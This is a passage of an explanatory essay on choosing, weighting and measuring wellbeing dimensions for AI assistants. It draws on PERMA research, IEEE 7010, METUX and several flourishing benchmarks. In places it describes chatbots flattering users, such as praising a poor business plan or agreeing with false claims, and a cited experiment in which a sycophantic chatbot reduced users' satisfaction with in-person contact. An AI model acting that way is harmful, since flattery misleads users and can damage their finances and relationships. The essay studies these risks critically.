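The 0.98 describes what the scales in each model share. Whatever is peculiar to one scale, such as relationships, drops out of the calculation along with measurement error. The individual scales in the same survey agreed much less closely:

| Pair of scales | Correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and positive emotions | 0.87 | 76% |
| Meaning and accomplishment | 0.79 | 62% |
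| Life satisfaction and relationships | 0.67 | 45% |
| Engagement and relationships | 0.37 | 14% |

Measurement error explains part of this. The engagement scale had a reliability of only 0.58, meaning that about 58% of the variation in its scores reflected real differences between people. The relationships scale had a reliability of 0.86. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without the error:

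0.37 ÷ √(0.58 × 0.86) ≈ 0.52

Even then, the two scales would share only about a quarter of their variation. Goodman and colleagues accept that the individual scales are not redundant, but they claim that combining five of them into a model does not produce a new type of wellbeing. They also point out that anyone can make such a model, because there are 2,289,653,184 ways to pick five dimensions from the 196 in the Linton review.

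Seligman (2018), in *PERMA and the building blocks of well-being*, accepted from the 0.98 correlation that Diener's measure is probably a useful indicator of overall wellbeing, but replied that he had proposed PERMA as a list of wellbeing's elements, not as a new type of wellbeing. In his baseball analogy, fans' ratings of a pitcher's fastball, curveball and knuckleball might together match their overall rating of the pitcher almost perfectly, but a coach who therefore ignored the separate pitches could only tell players to "pitch well".

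Seligman also suspects a halo effect, in which people who feel good about their lives rate every part of them highly. Goodman's participants answered everything on the same five-point scale, and the team acknowledges that some may have rushed, which would make the measures look more alike. Seligman would ask a husband to rate the marriage and a boss to rate the accomplishments. This is reasonable, but Goodman and colleagues knew of only one study that had used other people's reports, and it found no evidence of separate types of wellbeing.

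Researchers who study eudaimonic wellbeing have older evidence that it is distinct from hedonic wellbeing. *Eudaimonic and Hedonic Well-Being* (Ryff, Boylan and Kirsch, 2021) describes a 2002 study by Keyes, Shmotkin and Ryff that measured both in a national sample of US adults. The two were correlated, but a statistical model that treated them as separate fitted the data best. Many people scored high on both or low on both, while others scored notably higher on one than the other.

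Goodman and colleagues cite the same 2002 study as evidence that the two kinds overlap too much to count as separate. The two sides mostly agree about the data but disagree about how much overlap is too much. Better fit is weak evidence that the kinds are separate, because in a large sample a two-factor model can fit significantly better than a one-factor model even when the factors are nearly identical. In Goodman and colleagues' own analysis, the two-factor model's improvement in fit was statistically significant but negligible in size.

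Results also depend on the method. Joshanloo used an exploratory method, which lets every question relate to every factor, and found correlations of only 0.36 to 0.60 among hedonic, eudaimonic and social wellbeing. When Goodman and colleagues used an exploratory method on their own data, they found two factors that correlated at 0.85 and did not match either model. One factor combined relationships with mood and life satisfaction, and the other combined engagement, meaning and accomplishment. Simulations suggest that the confirmatory method can exaggerate correlations, but Goodman and colleagues object to relying on the exploratory method alone.

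*Web of well-being* (Merritt, Heshmati and colleagues, 2023) still described PERMA's added value as under debate. On balance, people's answers about their own wellbeing seem to contain a strong general component, and the named models divide up the rest somewhat arbitrarily. Individual dimensions may still carry information of their own. Ryff and colleagues report that the few studies to measure both hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing alongside health found independent effects of each.

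### Changing the answer options

If the dimensions were clearly separate in people's minds, researchers should find the same number of them however they asked. Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, tested this with an online panel of US adults run by the research organisation RAND. In 2012, 4,339 people answered a first survey, and 4,031 of them answered a second an average of about four weeks later. Both surveys asked how satisfied people were with their lives and how they had felt the day before.

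Participants rated 15 feelings, such as joyful, worried and tired, for the previous day. They were randomly assigned to answer on a seven-point scale, on a five-point scale or with yes or no. The seven-point ratings formed two factors, one positive and one negative. The five-point and yes-or-no answers each formed three, because tiredness, boredom and pain separated from feelings such as anger and worry.

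Kapteyn and colleagues think the third factor is probably a by-product of the cruder answer options, and they recommend scales with about seven points. But people took about 17 seconds to answer a seven-point question, compared with 8 for the other versions. The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which ones to keep. This team generally kept a factor only if it accounted for more variation than one average question, which is a common but fairly arbitrary rule.

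Question order may matter too. Answers to one question about happiness yesterday were associated mainly with life satisfaction, perhaps because the question came straight after one about satisfaction. A company that adds a mood question to an existing survey could get different results depending on where it places the question.

All the questions about current life satisfaction loaded on a single factor, as did the survey's one eudaimonic question, which asked whether the things people do are worthwhile. That fits Goodman's view. But life satisfaction and daily feelings related very differently to people's circumstances. People with incomes below $25,000 placed their lives 0.65 of a step lower on a ladder than people with incomes above $100,000, after adjusting for health, work, age and other differences. Feelings on the previous day had almost no relation to income. People with a partner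 were also more satisfied with their lives, but their feelings on the previous day differed little from those of people without one.

Even among questions on the same factor, the five-statement Satisfaction with Life Scale related differently to income, health and other characteristics than two of the three single questions about satisfaction did. Kapteyn and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure matters when studying what affects wellbeing. Some of the other differences they report are harder to trust. In the yes-or-no version, worse health went with more positive feelings, which looks more like reversed coding than a real result.

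### Why correlated dimensions can respond differently

A correlation across people shows whether those who score high on one dimension also tend to score high on another, but a company testing a feature needs to know whether changing the product moves both.

Suppose life satisfaction and connection to other people correlate at 0.90 among a chatbot's users, and each has an SD of 1. The company gives a new feature to a random half of these users. The feature lowers connection by 0.1 and does not change life satisfaction.

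The two halves now have slightly different average levels of connection, which adds a little to the variance (the square of the SD) of connection in the whole sample:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.0025

Chance decided who got the feature, so it has no systematic relation to satisfaction, and the covariance of the two dimensions (how much they vary together) is still 0.90. To get the new correlation, we divide the covariance by the two SDs. Satisfaction still has an SD of 1, while connection now has an SD of √1.0025:

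0.90 ÷ √1.0025 ≈ 0.899

The feature has harmed one dimension and not the other, but the correlation has fallen by only about 0.001. In a sample of 517, chance alone would typically move a correlation of 0.90 by about 0.008. Even if the feature lowered connection by 0.7 SD, which would be a huge effect for software, the correlation would still be about 0.85. If every user got the feature and lost the same amount of connection, the correlation would stay at exactly 0.90.

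The company could find the harm by comparing the two halves on each dimension separately. Apart from chance variation, connection would differ by 0.1 SD and satisfaction would not differ. The correlations in the dispute over PERMA cannot replace this comparison, because they come from surveys that did not test the effect of any change.

A high correlation is still some reason to expect two dimensions to move together. They may share causes, or one may affect the other. For example, users who lose touch with friends might become less satisfied a year later. But there is little direct evidence on whether the dimensions do move together. Seligman admits that little is known about which interventions affect which elements of PERMA.

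There is also little evidence about the instruments themselves. *Wellbeing measures for workers* (Jarden, Siegert and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 29 articles that developed or validated wellbeing questionnaires for workers. None reported responsiveness, an instrument's ability to detect change. Still, one dimension can change without another. In a trial covered later, in which people stopped using AI, loneliness changed but general wellbeing did not.

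### When one overall score is enough

A single overall measure of wellbeing is enough when a team wants to know roughly how its users are doing, or which of them are struggling. People who score very low on life satisfaction usually score low on many other dimensions too, and more people will complete a short survey than a long one.

An overall score also works well for a feature that affects everything a little. Suppose a team averages five dimensions that each have an SD of 1 and correlate with one another at 0.61, the average across the scales in Goodman's survey. The SD of that average is:

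√((1 + 4 × 0.61) ÷ 5) ≈ 0.83

If a feature raises all five dimensions by 0.1, their average also rises by 0.1, which is 0.12 of the average's SD (0.1 ÷ 0.83). The average then shows the effect slightly more clearly than any single dimension would.

If the feature raises only one dimension by 0.1, the average rises by 0.02, or 0.024 of its SD. The number of users needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size in SDs, so the team would need about 17 times as many users to detect this effect in the overall score as in the dimension that changed.

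A team should keep dimensions separate when it has reason to think that a feature will affect one more than the others, or push two in opposite directions. Ruth's companion chatbot is an obvious example. Separate dimensions also help designers decide what to change. Martela and Sheldon (2019) argue similarly for measuring psychological needs, which they think can help explain how economic and social conditions affect people's wellbeing.

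A team can keep dimensions separate without measuring all 196, or even all five parts of PERMA. *The Scales of General Well-Being (SGWB)* (Longo, Coyne and Joseph, 2017) treats wellbeing as having a general component but still identifies fourteen narrower ones, including calmness and optimism. A product team will rarely have room for fourteen. If it has room for two or three, it should include the dimension that the feature seems most likely to harm, even if that dimension correlates strongly with the overall score. For the warmer assistant, that would mean asking about loneliness as well as life satisfaction.

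## Choosing and weighting dimensions for a given system

Loneliness is a sensible addition to the warmer assistant's survey, but it came from a guess about what a warmer tone might harm. Such a guess can miss other effects, for example that a warmer assistant might make users more likely to follow bad advice or change how they treat people who have never used it. Engineers, psychologists and designers have each published a procedure for choosing dimensions more systematically.

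### IEEE 7010: starting with everything

In May 2020, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, published IEEE 7010, which sets out how to assess the effect of AI systems on human wellbeing. Companies follow it voluntarily, and IEEE classes it as a recommended practice, which is stricter than a guide but looser than a full standard. In their paper *IEEE 7010*, Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, who helped to write the document, call it the first international standard to deal explicitly with AI's effects on wellbeing.

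The method centers on an impact assessment with five activities. The company begins by answering questions about its system: what it is, what need it meets, who uses it (including people it was not designed for), who else it might affect, and how likely its good and bad effects are. It then asks users and other affected people similar questions in interviews or focus groups. The maker of a school product, for example, would talk to students, teachers, parents and administrators.

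Next, the company builds a dashboard of indicators. Schiff and colleagues say the standard has twelve domains, but they name eleven: affect (roughly, mood), community, culture, education, economy, environment, health, human settlements, government, psychological wellbeing and work. Each domain comes with sample indicators, mostly from established surveys. For each indicator it picks, the company records the source, the domain, the reason for choosing it and any changes it made. It may need to adapt some indicators, because one designed for a whole country can be too coarse for a single product.

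The remaining activities are collecting data, analysing them to improve the system, and repeating the process. The company takes a baseline and then measures again over time, among users, other affected people and a statistically similar population. Schiff and colleagues admit that it is hard to link a change in these figures to a particular product, but they don't think this is a reason to stop measuring.

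The main strength of IEEE 7010 is its breadth. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) contrasts it with approaches that focus mostly on bias and transparency, and gives the example of a developer that discovers its product might increase air pollution. A team that had started from loneliness would probably have missed this effect.

Because the standard is so broad, the company chooses most of the indicators itself. Musikanski (2020), who chaired the group that wrote the standard, describes it in *A Short Review of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)* as including a "near encyclopedic collection of well-being indicators". In Schiff and colleagues' description of the dashboard, the company has to explain why it chose each indicator but not why it left others out. A chatbot company could therefore produce a well-documented dashboard that has no indicator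 about users' friends.

It is also unclear how much anyone uses the standard. Schiff and colleagues, writing shortly after its publication, knew of no case studies. The IEEE catalogue entry (2020) lists the standard as active and shows no current projects for the working group. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* now aims to continue the work with new indicators, practical guides and proposals for extending 7010.

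### METUX: three needs at six levels

Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018), in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, avoid the long menu by fixing the dimensions in advance. Their model, METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), always uses the three needs of self-determination theory: autonomy, competence and relatedness. The designer's job is to check whether a product satisfies or frustrates these needs at six levels, which the model calls spheres. For the warmer assistant, the makers might ask:

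| Sphere | Question about the warmer assistant |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Did people start using it willingly, or because an employer told them to? |
| Interface | Do they feel in control of the conversation and able to get what they want from it? |
| Task | Does talking through a problem with it leave them feeling capable? |
| Behaviour | Do they feel more capable and connected when they deal with the friend or colleague concerned? |
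| Life | Do they feel more autonomous, capable and connected overall? |
| Society | What happens to people who don't use it? |

The levels matter because a product can satisfy a need at one level and frustrate it at another. Peters and colleagues give the example of a casual game so satisfying to play that it crowds out the player's relationships. They treat this as a sign of addiction, and conclude that any company claiming its product improves wellbeing, or even does no harm, has to measure at the level of life. A warm assistant could fail in the same way if it is good company in the interface but its users see less of other people.

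METUX comes with questionnaires for several of the spheres. The life questionnaire asks users to rate statements such as "I spend more time on the technology than I feel I should". This is quick, but it relies on users to judge how the product has affected them, and they may not know.

Peters and colleagues also argue that the three needs are safe to aim for because nobody can feel too willing, too capable or too connected. That is doubtful for a chat assistant. If it praises a poor business plan, the user may feel more competent and then lose their savings. The argument works better if the aim is to meet the needs rather than to make users feel that they are met.

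Evidence for the METUX model is still thin. *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education* (Jeno, Diseth and Grytnes, 2021) reports a survey of 426 students about a digital learning tool of their choice. Students who felt autonomous and competent with the interface tended to feel the same about the task, and those who felt competent at the task reported higher wellbeing. Satisfaction with the task did not predict learning. The students answered only once, so the survey cannot show what caused what. It also left out relatedness, the need that a warm assistant probably affects most.

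*Relationship-Centered Care* (2026) applies the six spheres to AI in mental health care, with relatedness at the centre. It proposes that designers consider all of a patient's relationships, not just the one with the AI. For the warmer assistant, designers would also consider users' friends and partners, whom a survey of users misses.

### Positive AI: letting the setting decide

Designers can also choose dimensions without starting from a menu or a fixed list. In *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence*, van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert (2024) present a five-phase method that grew partly out of IEEE 7010. They think the standard lacks guidance for designers on turning an assessment into changes to a product. In their method, designers choose the dimensions in the first phase, contextualising.

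Designers first read the research on wellbeing and on products like theirs, and list the parts of the system that might matter, such as the interface and the algorithms. Then they use interviews, focus groups and observation to find out which aspects of wellbeing those parts seem to affect. They repeatedly compare what users tell them with what the research supports. The result is a contextual model in which the links between features and dimensions are still hypotheses.

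In the paper's fictional streaming service, the designers start with two links from the literature between such services and wellbeing. Personalised recommendations may make viewers less open to new perspectives, while making their own playlists may give them a feeling of control. The designers would check both links with viewers before looking for a questionnaire on personal growth and a way of scoring playlists.

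Three master's students at Delft University of Technology tried the whole method in 2023. One redesigned a dating app and chose autonomy and relatedness. Another worked on a food app and, after workshops with users, chose being present at meals and a sense of belonging instead of the usual calorie counts. The third chose personal growth for a music service, but defined it as listening more to unfamiliar genres. This is still a usage statistic, and it reflects personal growth only if hearing new music makes people grow.

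None of the students had designed for wellbeing before, and they found the literature overwhelming. They couldn't tell when they had read enough to move on. "You don't really know when you are doing it right," one of them said. They grew more confident as they tested their ideas on users, but they also had weekly meetings with a supervisory team that included the method's creators, support that a product team wouldn't have.

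Van der Maden and colleagues then asked 17 experts to judge the results. All of them identified as experts in design, ten also in AI and seven in wellbeing. Each read three illustrated stories of 700 to 900 words about someone using one of the new apps. They rated on a seven-point scale whether the benefit to wellbeing was realistic and whether a company would want to build the app and be able to. The average ratings were moderately high, but two experts found the stories too positive.

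This is weak evidence that the method picks the right dimensions. The experts rated stories that the method's creators had helped to write, and the study did not measure any user's wellbeing over time. It also had no comparison group of students who were only told to design for wellbeing, which van der Maden and colleagues suggest for a future study.

### A short list for the warmer assistant

The contextualising step still suits the warmer assistant best, because its makers know which feature they changed and need to find out what it affects. They might start with eight candidate dimensions from their reading: life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, contact with other people, autonomy, accurate beliefs, sleep and purpose. They would then work out that the new tone changes how the assistant responds to personal messages, how readily it disagrees and how it ends a conversation, but not what it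 remembers.

Suppose the makers interview thirty users and ten of those users' partners or housemates. Several users say the assistant comforts them after a bad day, and some now ask it about decisions they used to discuss with a friend. Two partners say they hear about problems later than they used to. Nobody mentions sleep. The makers keep a dimension if they can describe how the assistant's tone might affect it and if a bad result would make them change something.

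| Dimension | Reason for including it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Comfort is the likeliest benefit, so a gain should appear here first | How often users felt lonely in the past two weeks |
| Contact with people | The assistant may replace calls to friends without users minding | On how many days last week they talked properly with a friend or relative |
| Autonomy | Users may find it harder to disagree with a friendlier assistant | Whether their recent decisions felt like their own |
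| Life satisfaction | It allows comparison with earlier surveys and may pick up effects nobody predicted | The existing question, from 0 to 10 |

*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) explains why a team should ask about both loneliness and social contact. Someone whose loneliness score hasn't changed may still be spending fewer hours with loved ones, or have fewer people to call when ill. The paper also describes a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and others in which people who used a more sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their in-person social interactions.

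The makers drop sleep because they have no reason, from the interviews or the tone itself, to expect an effect on it. They would put it back for a feature such as late-night notifications. They drop purpose because a change of tone is unlikely to affect it much within a few months, and mood because they already have a question on loneliness and want to keep the survey short. Dropping mood is the hardest to justify, since daily feelings and life satisfaction can respond quite differently.

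Accurate beliefs are harder to leave out, because a warmer assistant may agree with false claims. Users can't report mistakes they haven't noticed, so the makers would do better to test the assistant's answers directly.

### What recent AI evaluations chose

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, July 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a fixed set of 1,229 questions used to score AI models. The questions cover seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. About seven in ten have a fixed right answer. The rest ask for advice, and other AI models judge the replies, acting as experts in each dimension.

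The first six dimensions come from VanderWeele's account of flourishing. Gloo, the company that directed the research, and its partners added faith. VanderWeele treats religious community as a pathway to flourishing, like family, work or education, and not as one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues give two reasons for including faith. The better one is that many religious people regard communion with God as central to a good life. The other is research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, showing that people with an active church life tend to flourish more in other ways. But marriage and education also go with higher wellbeing, so the same reasoning would support adding them.

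*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a 2026 benchmark led by the MIT Media Lab, is much larger. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues collected 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks and grouped them into psychological, physical and social domains. Each metric describes a behaviour and labels it good or bad for users. For example, helping a student reason towards an answer is labelled good. The team ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, which is six per metric for each model if spread evenly. An AI model then judged whether each behaviour occurred.

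The models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the bad ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where they avoided the bad behaviours 16.3% of the time. Neither the Flourishing AI Benchmark nor Ruan and colleagues' framework has a separate dimension for learning, so a developer who used either might not notice the problem.

Both benchmarks score how models behave and don't measure whether anyone's life got better or worse. More than a fifth of the questions in the Flourishing AI Benchmark test knowledge of anatomy, medicine and nutrition. Answering them well shows that a model knows some medicine, but its users may be no healthier. ImpactBench is closer to real use because its conversations have several turns, but its users are simulated, so it can't measure effects on their lives, such as losing touch with friends.

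The judging adds some error as well. In the ImpactBench cases that human experts reviewed, the majority of experts agreed with the AI judge 83.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, was 0.667. These figures imply that luck alone would have produced agreement in about half the cases:

(0.833 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.67

Benchmarks are still useful for catching bad behaviour before release, when there are no users to survey. But a developer who wants to know whether the behaviour matters needs data from people.

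Ruan and colleagues' Flourishing Metrics, published in August 2026, cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and combine surveys with records such as sickness absence or air quality. Ruan and colleagues also propose a "return on flourishing", which divides the change in flourishing by the resources used to achieve it. They have not yet tested any of this in a field trial, and say it is not ready to serve as an automatic target for an AI system.

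| Framework | Dimensions | What it scores | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing AI Benchmark | Character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances, faith | Models' answers to questions | Geometric mean |
| ImpactBench | Psychological, physical and social domains | Models' behaviour in simulated conversations | Rankings vary with the weights |
| Flourishing Metrics | Physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual, planetary | People and their surroundings | Weighted sum, with a minimum for each dimension |

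### How averages and weights change the result

A team that wants one overall score has to decide how far a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. Suppose one assistant scores 90, 90 and 40 on three dimensions, while another scores 72 on all three. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, puts the uneven assistant ahead:

(90 + 90 + 40) ÷ 3 ≈ 73.3, against 72

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, here the cube root because there are three of them. It reverses the order:

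∛(90 × 90 × 40) ≈ 68.7, against 72

A one-point gain raises the arithmetic mean by the same amount on any dimension, but a small gain on the dimension at 40 raises the geometric mean 2.25 times as much (90 ÷ 40) as an equally small gain on a dimension at 90. Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strength in one area could not hide weakness in another.

Using a geometric rather than an arithmetic mean affected the published results only slightly. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56 overall and Mistral Small 3 scored 55, but with an arithmetic mean of the same seven dimension scores, Mistral would have led by 57.9 to 57.1. A geometric mean also fails for scores that can be negative, such as changes in wellbeing, so it would not have worked for the warmer assistant's survey results.

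The choice of dimensions made a bigger difference. OpenAI's o3, the top model in that 2025 test and now long out of date, scored 87 for character, 79 for relationships, 43 for faith, 88 for finances, 68 for happiness, 66 for meaning and 83 for health. The geometric mean of all seven is:

(87 × 79 × 43 × 88 × 68 × 66 × 83)^(1/7) ≈ 72

Without faith, it is:

(87 × 79 × 88 × 68 × 66 × 83)^(1/6) ≈ 78

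Counting faith at half the weight of the others would give about 75. The model's answers are the same in each case.

o3 answered 74% of the questions about world religions correctly, so lack of knowledge was not the main reason for its low faith score. It scored 43 on requests for advice about faith. On questions about other topics, it scored only 25 for how well its answers supported faith when the judge thought faith was relevant. Someone who doesn't want an assistant to bring up religion when they ask about their pension might prefer a low score on those questions.

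Dropping faith would not have changed the order of the top three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have risen from 68 to about 74.5 and Grok 3 from 67 to about 73.5, so both would still have been behind o3. Every model scored poorly on faith, from 26 to 43, and removing a dimension like that raises all the scores but changes the ranking little. Dropping faith matters more to a company that wants to know how far its model is from the benchmark's target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary.

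Changing the weights affects rankings more when models have different strengths. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the order of models in ImpactBench shifted with the weights, the benchmark and the age of the simulated user. Suppose one model shows good behaviours 76% of the time and avoids bad ones 45% of the time, while another scores 62% and 65%. With equal weights, the second model scores higher, by 63.5 to 60.5. If good behaviours count for 80% of the total, the first scores higher, by 69.8 to 62.6.

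Equal weights give more influence to whichever dimension varies most. The ten models in ImpactBench differed by up to 38.6 points on avoiding bad behaviours but by only 15.9 points on showing good ones. A ranking that weighted the two equally would mostly reflect how well the models avoided bad behaviours.

The makers of the warmer assistant have the same problem. Suppose, for the moment, that the new tone caused every change in their survey. In SDs, and with positive numbers meaning an improvement, loneliness changed by +0.20, life satisfaction by −0.10, contact with people by −0.05 and autonomy by 0. With equal weights, the overall effect is slightly positive:

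(0.20 − 0.10 − 0.05 + 0) ÷ 4 ≈ +0.01

If life satisfaction gets half the weight, loneliness and contact a fifth each and autonomy a tenth, it is slightly negative:

(0.2 × 0.20) − (0.5 × 0.10) − (0.2 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0) = −0.02

Both sets of weights are easy to defend, so if the makers choose between them after seeing the results, they can report whichever answer they like. They should fix the weights beforehand and also publish the separate results.

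### Minimum floors

A floor is a minimum for one dimension that no gain elsewhere can make up for. With a floor of 50, the assistant that scored 90, 90 and 40 fails whichever average the team uses. If the makers of the warmer assistant had decided that no dimension may fall by more than 0.05 SD, the drop of 0.10 in life satisfaction would have ruled out keeping the current tone. They would not have needed to settle the weights first.

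Under Ruan and colleagues' rule for deciding whether to expand the use of an AI system, the overall return on flourishing must be positive, but no important dimension may fall below an agreed minimum and no affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold under other reasonable weights and measures, and the system should do at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

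Ruan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that introduces AI into 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15%, errors fall by 12% and the company makes money, but workers lose autonomy, financial security, contact with their team and meaning in their work. In an ordinary business case, this would count as a success. Under their rule, the company would have to redesign the jobs before going further, for instance by guaranteeing retraining or giving workers a say in how the system operates.

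A company can detect a large loss among a few users that barely changes the average by setting a minimum wellbeing level for each group, provided it has identified the right group.

Floors also have drawbacks. A floor of 50 separates 49 from 51 but treats 51 and 90 the same. A company can also set floors so low that nothing fails. With a floor of 35, the uneven assistant would pass and then win on the arithmetic mean. And a system that falls below the floor on one dimension is rejected however well it scores on the others. If the Flourishing AI Benchmark had required at least 50 on every dimension, their faith scores alone would have failed all 28 models, so whoever added that dimension would in effect have rejected every model.

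### Who should choose, and the charge of paternalism

Developers know their system best and can act quickly, but they also benefit from a list of dimensions on which their product does well. Ruan and colleagues want the weights and floors to come from the people affected, from ethical and legal requirements, and from discussion of the particular setting, rather than from the deploying company alone.

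Experts can keep out badly worded questions and badly defined dimensions, but they have not agreed on a list of dimensions. Hilliard et al. and Ruan et al. both started from VanderWeele's framework. One team added faith, while the other added the planet, widened meaning into spiritual wellbeing and stopped listing character separately. Expertise in measurement doesn't settle which of these changes was right.

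Affected communities have the best claim to say what matters in their own lives, and they notice things that outsiders miss, as the partners did in the example of the warmer assistant. But workshop participants may not be typical, and people sometimes lower their expectations to fit what they have. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend moving between users' accounts and established measures, which seems right, though they give no rule for when the two conflict.

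Each user could also choose their own dimensions. A religious user could ask for an assistant that takes faith seriously, and another user could turn that off. This respects their differences, but if everyone has a different list, nobody can say whether the product is good for its users overall. Months of conversation may also change what a user wants, which would give the assistant some influence over the standard its makers use to judge it.

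Critics of wellbeing targets object that a company should not decide what is good for competent adults. If Ruth would rather spend her evenings with a chatbot than with her friends, that is up to her, and an assistant that kept nudging her to go out would be treating her like a child. The objection is stronger when one company applies the same idea of a good life to millions of people, many of whom would reject it if asked.

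One reply is that no assistant can be neutral. Every assistant has some tone and some way of ending a conversation, and a company that tunes these for return visits is also making a choice about users' lives, without considering what is good for them. Companies therefore can't avoid influencing people, but that alone doesn't justify pushing users towards a contested ideal, which is arguably worse than failing to help them.

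The charge of paternalism applies much more clearly to an assistant that pursues a goal for a user who never agreed to it than to a company that measures how its product affects users. A company that asks a sample of willing users how often they see their friends has not interfered with anyone. If it finds that a feature is causing people to see their friends less, it can change the feature, warn users or let them switch it off, without telling them how to spend their evenings.

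Autonomy can be one of the dimensions, as it is in METUX. An assistant that nags its users would then score lower on it. In a weighted average, better health or more contact with friends could still offset the lower score, so a team that takes the objection seriously should set a minimum score for autonomy.

Laukkonen and colleagues try to meet the objection through their choice of target, "positive alignment", which Ruan and colleagues summarise as support for flourishing that is pluralistic, sensitive to context and directed by the user. An assistant built this way would help people pursue their own idea of a good life rather than its makers' idea. This answers much of the objection, but someone still has to decide what the assistant does when a user's stated goals conflict, or when the user wants something that harms them or somebody else.

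The charge would be much weaker if users decided what the assistant tries to do for them, while affected people and independent experts decided which dimensions the company has to report and where to set the floors. Ruth could then tell her chatbot never to mention her friends, but the company would still have to find out whether people like her were losing touch with theirs.

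## Telling a real change in wellbeing from noise

To find out whether users are losing touch with their friends or becoming less satisfied with their lives, a company has to survey them more than once and compare the answers. But people's answers change even when nothing in their lives has. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes a study in which Lucas and two colleagues asked people at the start of an interview, and again about an hour later, how satisfied they were with their lives. The two answers correlated at only 0.62, although little can have happened in people's lives in between. Both answers correlated about equally with what the same people had said in earlier years, so neither was clearly better.

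### What a score is made of

Psychologists who follow the same people for years often divide a wellbeing score into four parts:

score = stable level + slow change + passing state + measurement error

The stable level is where a person tends to stay for decades. Slow change comes from things like a new job or a long illness, and most of it carries over from one year to the next. A passing state is real but short, such as a bad week. Measurement error is everything else, such as when someone hesitates between 6 and 7 and picks more or less at random. A warmer assistant that comforts people after a bad day would affect the passing state, while one that gradually replaced their friends would cause slow change.

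Nobody can see these parts in a single answer, but researchers can estimate their size from how the correlation between two answers falls as the time between them grows. Suppose the stable level accounts for 36% of the variation in scores, slow change for 31%, passing states for 8% and error for 25%, which is roughly in line with the results of long-running national surveys. If the slow part correlates at 0.9 from one year to the next, two answers one year apart should correlate at:

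0.36 + (0.31 × 0.9) ≈ 0.64

Ten years apart, they should correlate at:

0.36 + (0.31 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.47

The correlation never drops below 0.36, because the stable level doesn't change. Extending the curve back to a gap of zero between surveys gives 0.67 rather than 1. Passing states and error account for the other 0.33, because they don't carry over from one survey to the next.

To separate passing states from error, researchers need answers to other questions asked on the same day. If someone's satisfaction with life, health and work all dip together, the dip is probably real. In *Estimating the reliability of single-item life satisfaction measures*, Lucas and Donnellan (2012) used this approach on four national surveys that had followed more than 68,000 people in total. Once they stopped counting passing states as error, their estimates of reliability, the share of variation that reflects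 real differences, rose by an average of 16%.

Lucas puts the reliability of a single life satisfaction question at about 0.67 in his earlier work with Donnellan and closer to 0.75 in the 2012 study. *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change* quotes 0.72 for the 2012 study, so 0.7 is a fair round figure. Longer instruments are more reliable. In *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, total scores on the five-statement Satisfaction with Life Scale correlated at 0.66 over six years, higher than for any single statement.

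Daily feelings are about as repeatable as life satisfaction, which is surprising given how much moods vary. In *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (2008), Krueger and Schkade interviewed 229 women on two Thursdays, two weeks apart. The women's net feelings over the previous day (positive minus negative) correlated at 0.64, compared with 0.59 for life satisfaction. Later studies that Lucas reviews found correlations of 0.40 to 0.60 over four weeks for feelings on a single day.

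Correlations between repeated answers measure stability, which is not quite the same as reliability. A German survey asks how often people have felt angry, worried, happy or sad in the past four weeks. According to *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany*, its scores correlated at 0.54 when a small sample answered again four to seven weeks later. Some of that instability is error, but some people's feelings had probably changed between the two surveys.

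### How large a change has to be

After the hypothetical assistant got its warmer tone, users' mean life satisfaction fell from 7.2 to 7.0, with an SD of 2.0. Random errors in individual answers largely cancel out in an average, so the meaning of the fall depends on how many people answered. The standard error of a difference is the amount by which it would typically vary through the luck of who happened to be in each survey. With 400 different people in each, it is:

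√(2.0² ÷ 400 + 2.0² ÷ 400) ≈ 0.14

The fall is about 1.4 times its standard error. If nothing had changed among users as a whole, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 16% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a fall of 0.48 to a rise of 0.08.

With 4,000 people in each survey, the standard error shrinks to 0.045, and the fall is about 4.5 times that size. Chance differences in who answered would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 tries. The makers can be confident that the second group's answers really were lower, but they still don't know why.

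They should also be less impressed by the 4.5 than it seems to deserve. Bad news or a public holiday can move everyone's answers at once, and a larger sample doesn't average that away. Suppose events like these make the true monthly mean vary with an SD of 0.1, independently from month to month. The standard error of the difference, even with 4,000 people per survey, is then:

√(0.045² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.15

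A fall of 0.2 is within the range of ordinary ups and downs. The makers can only learn how much their average normally moves by repeating the same survey over many months before they change anything.

Asking the same people both times helps in a different way, because each person's stable level cancels out. If the two answers correlate at 0.6, the standard error with only 400 people is:

√(2 × 2.0² × (1 − 0.6) ÷ 400) ≈ 0.09

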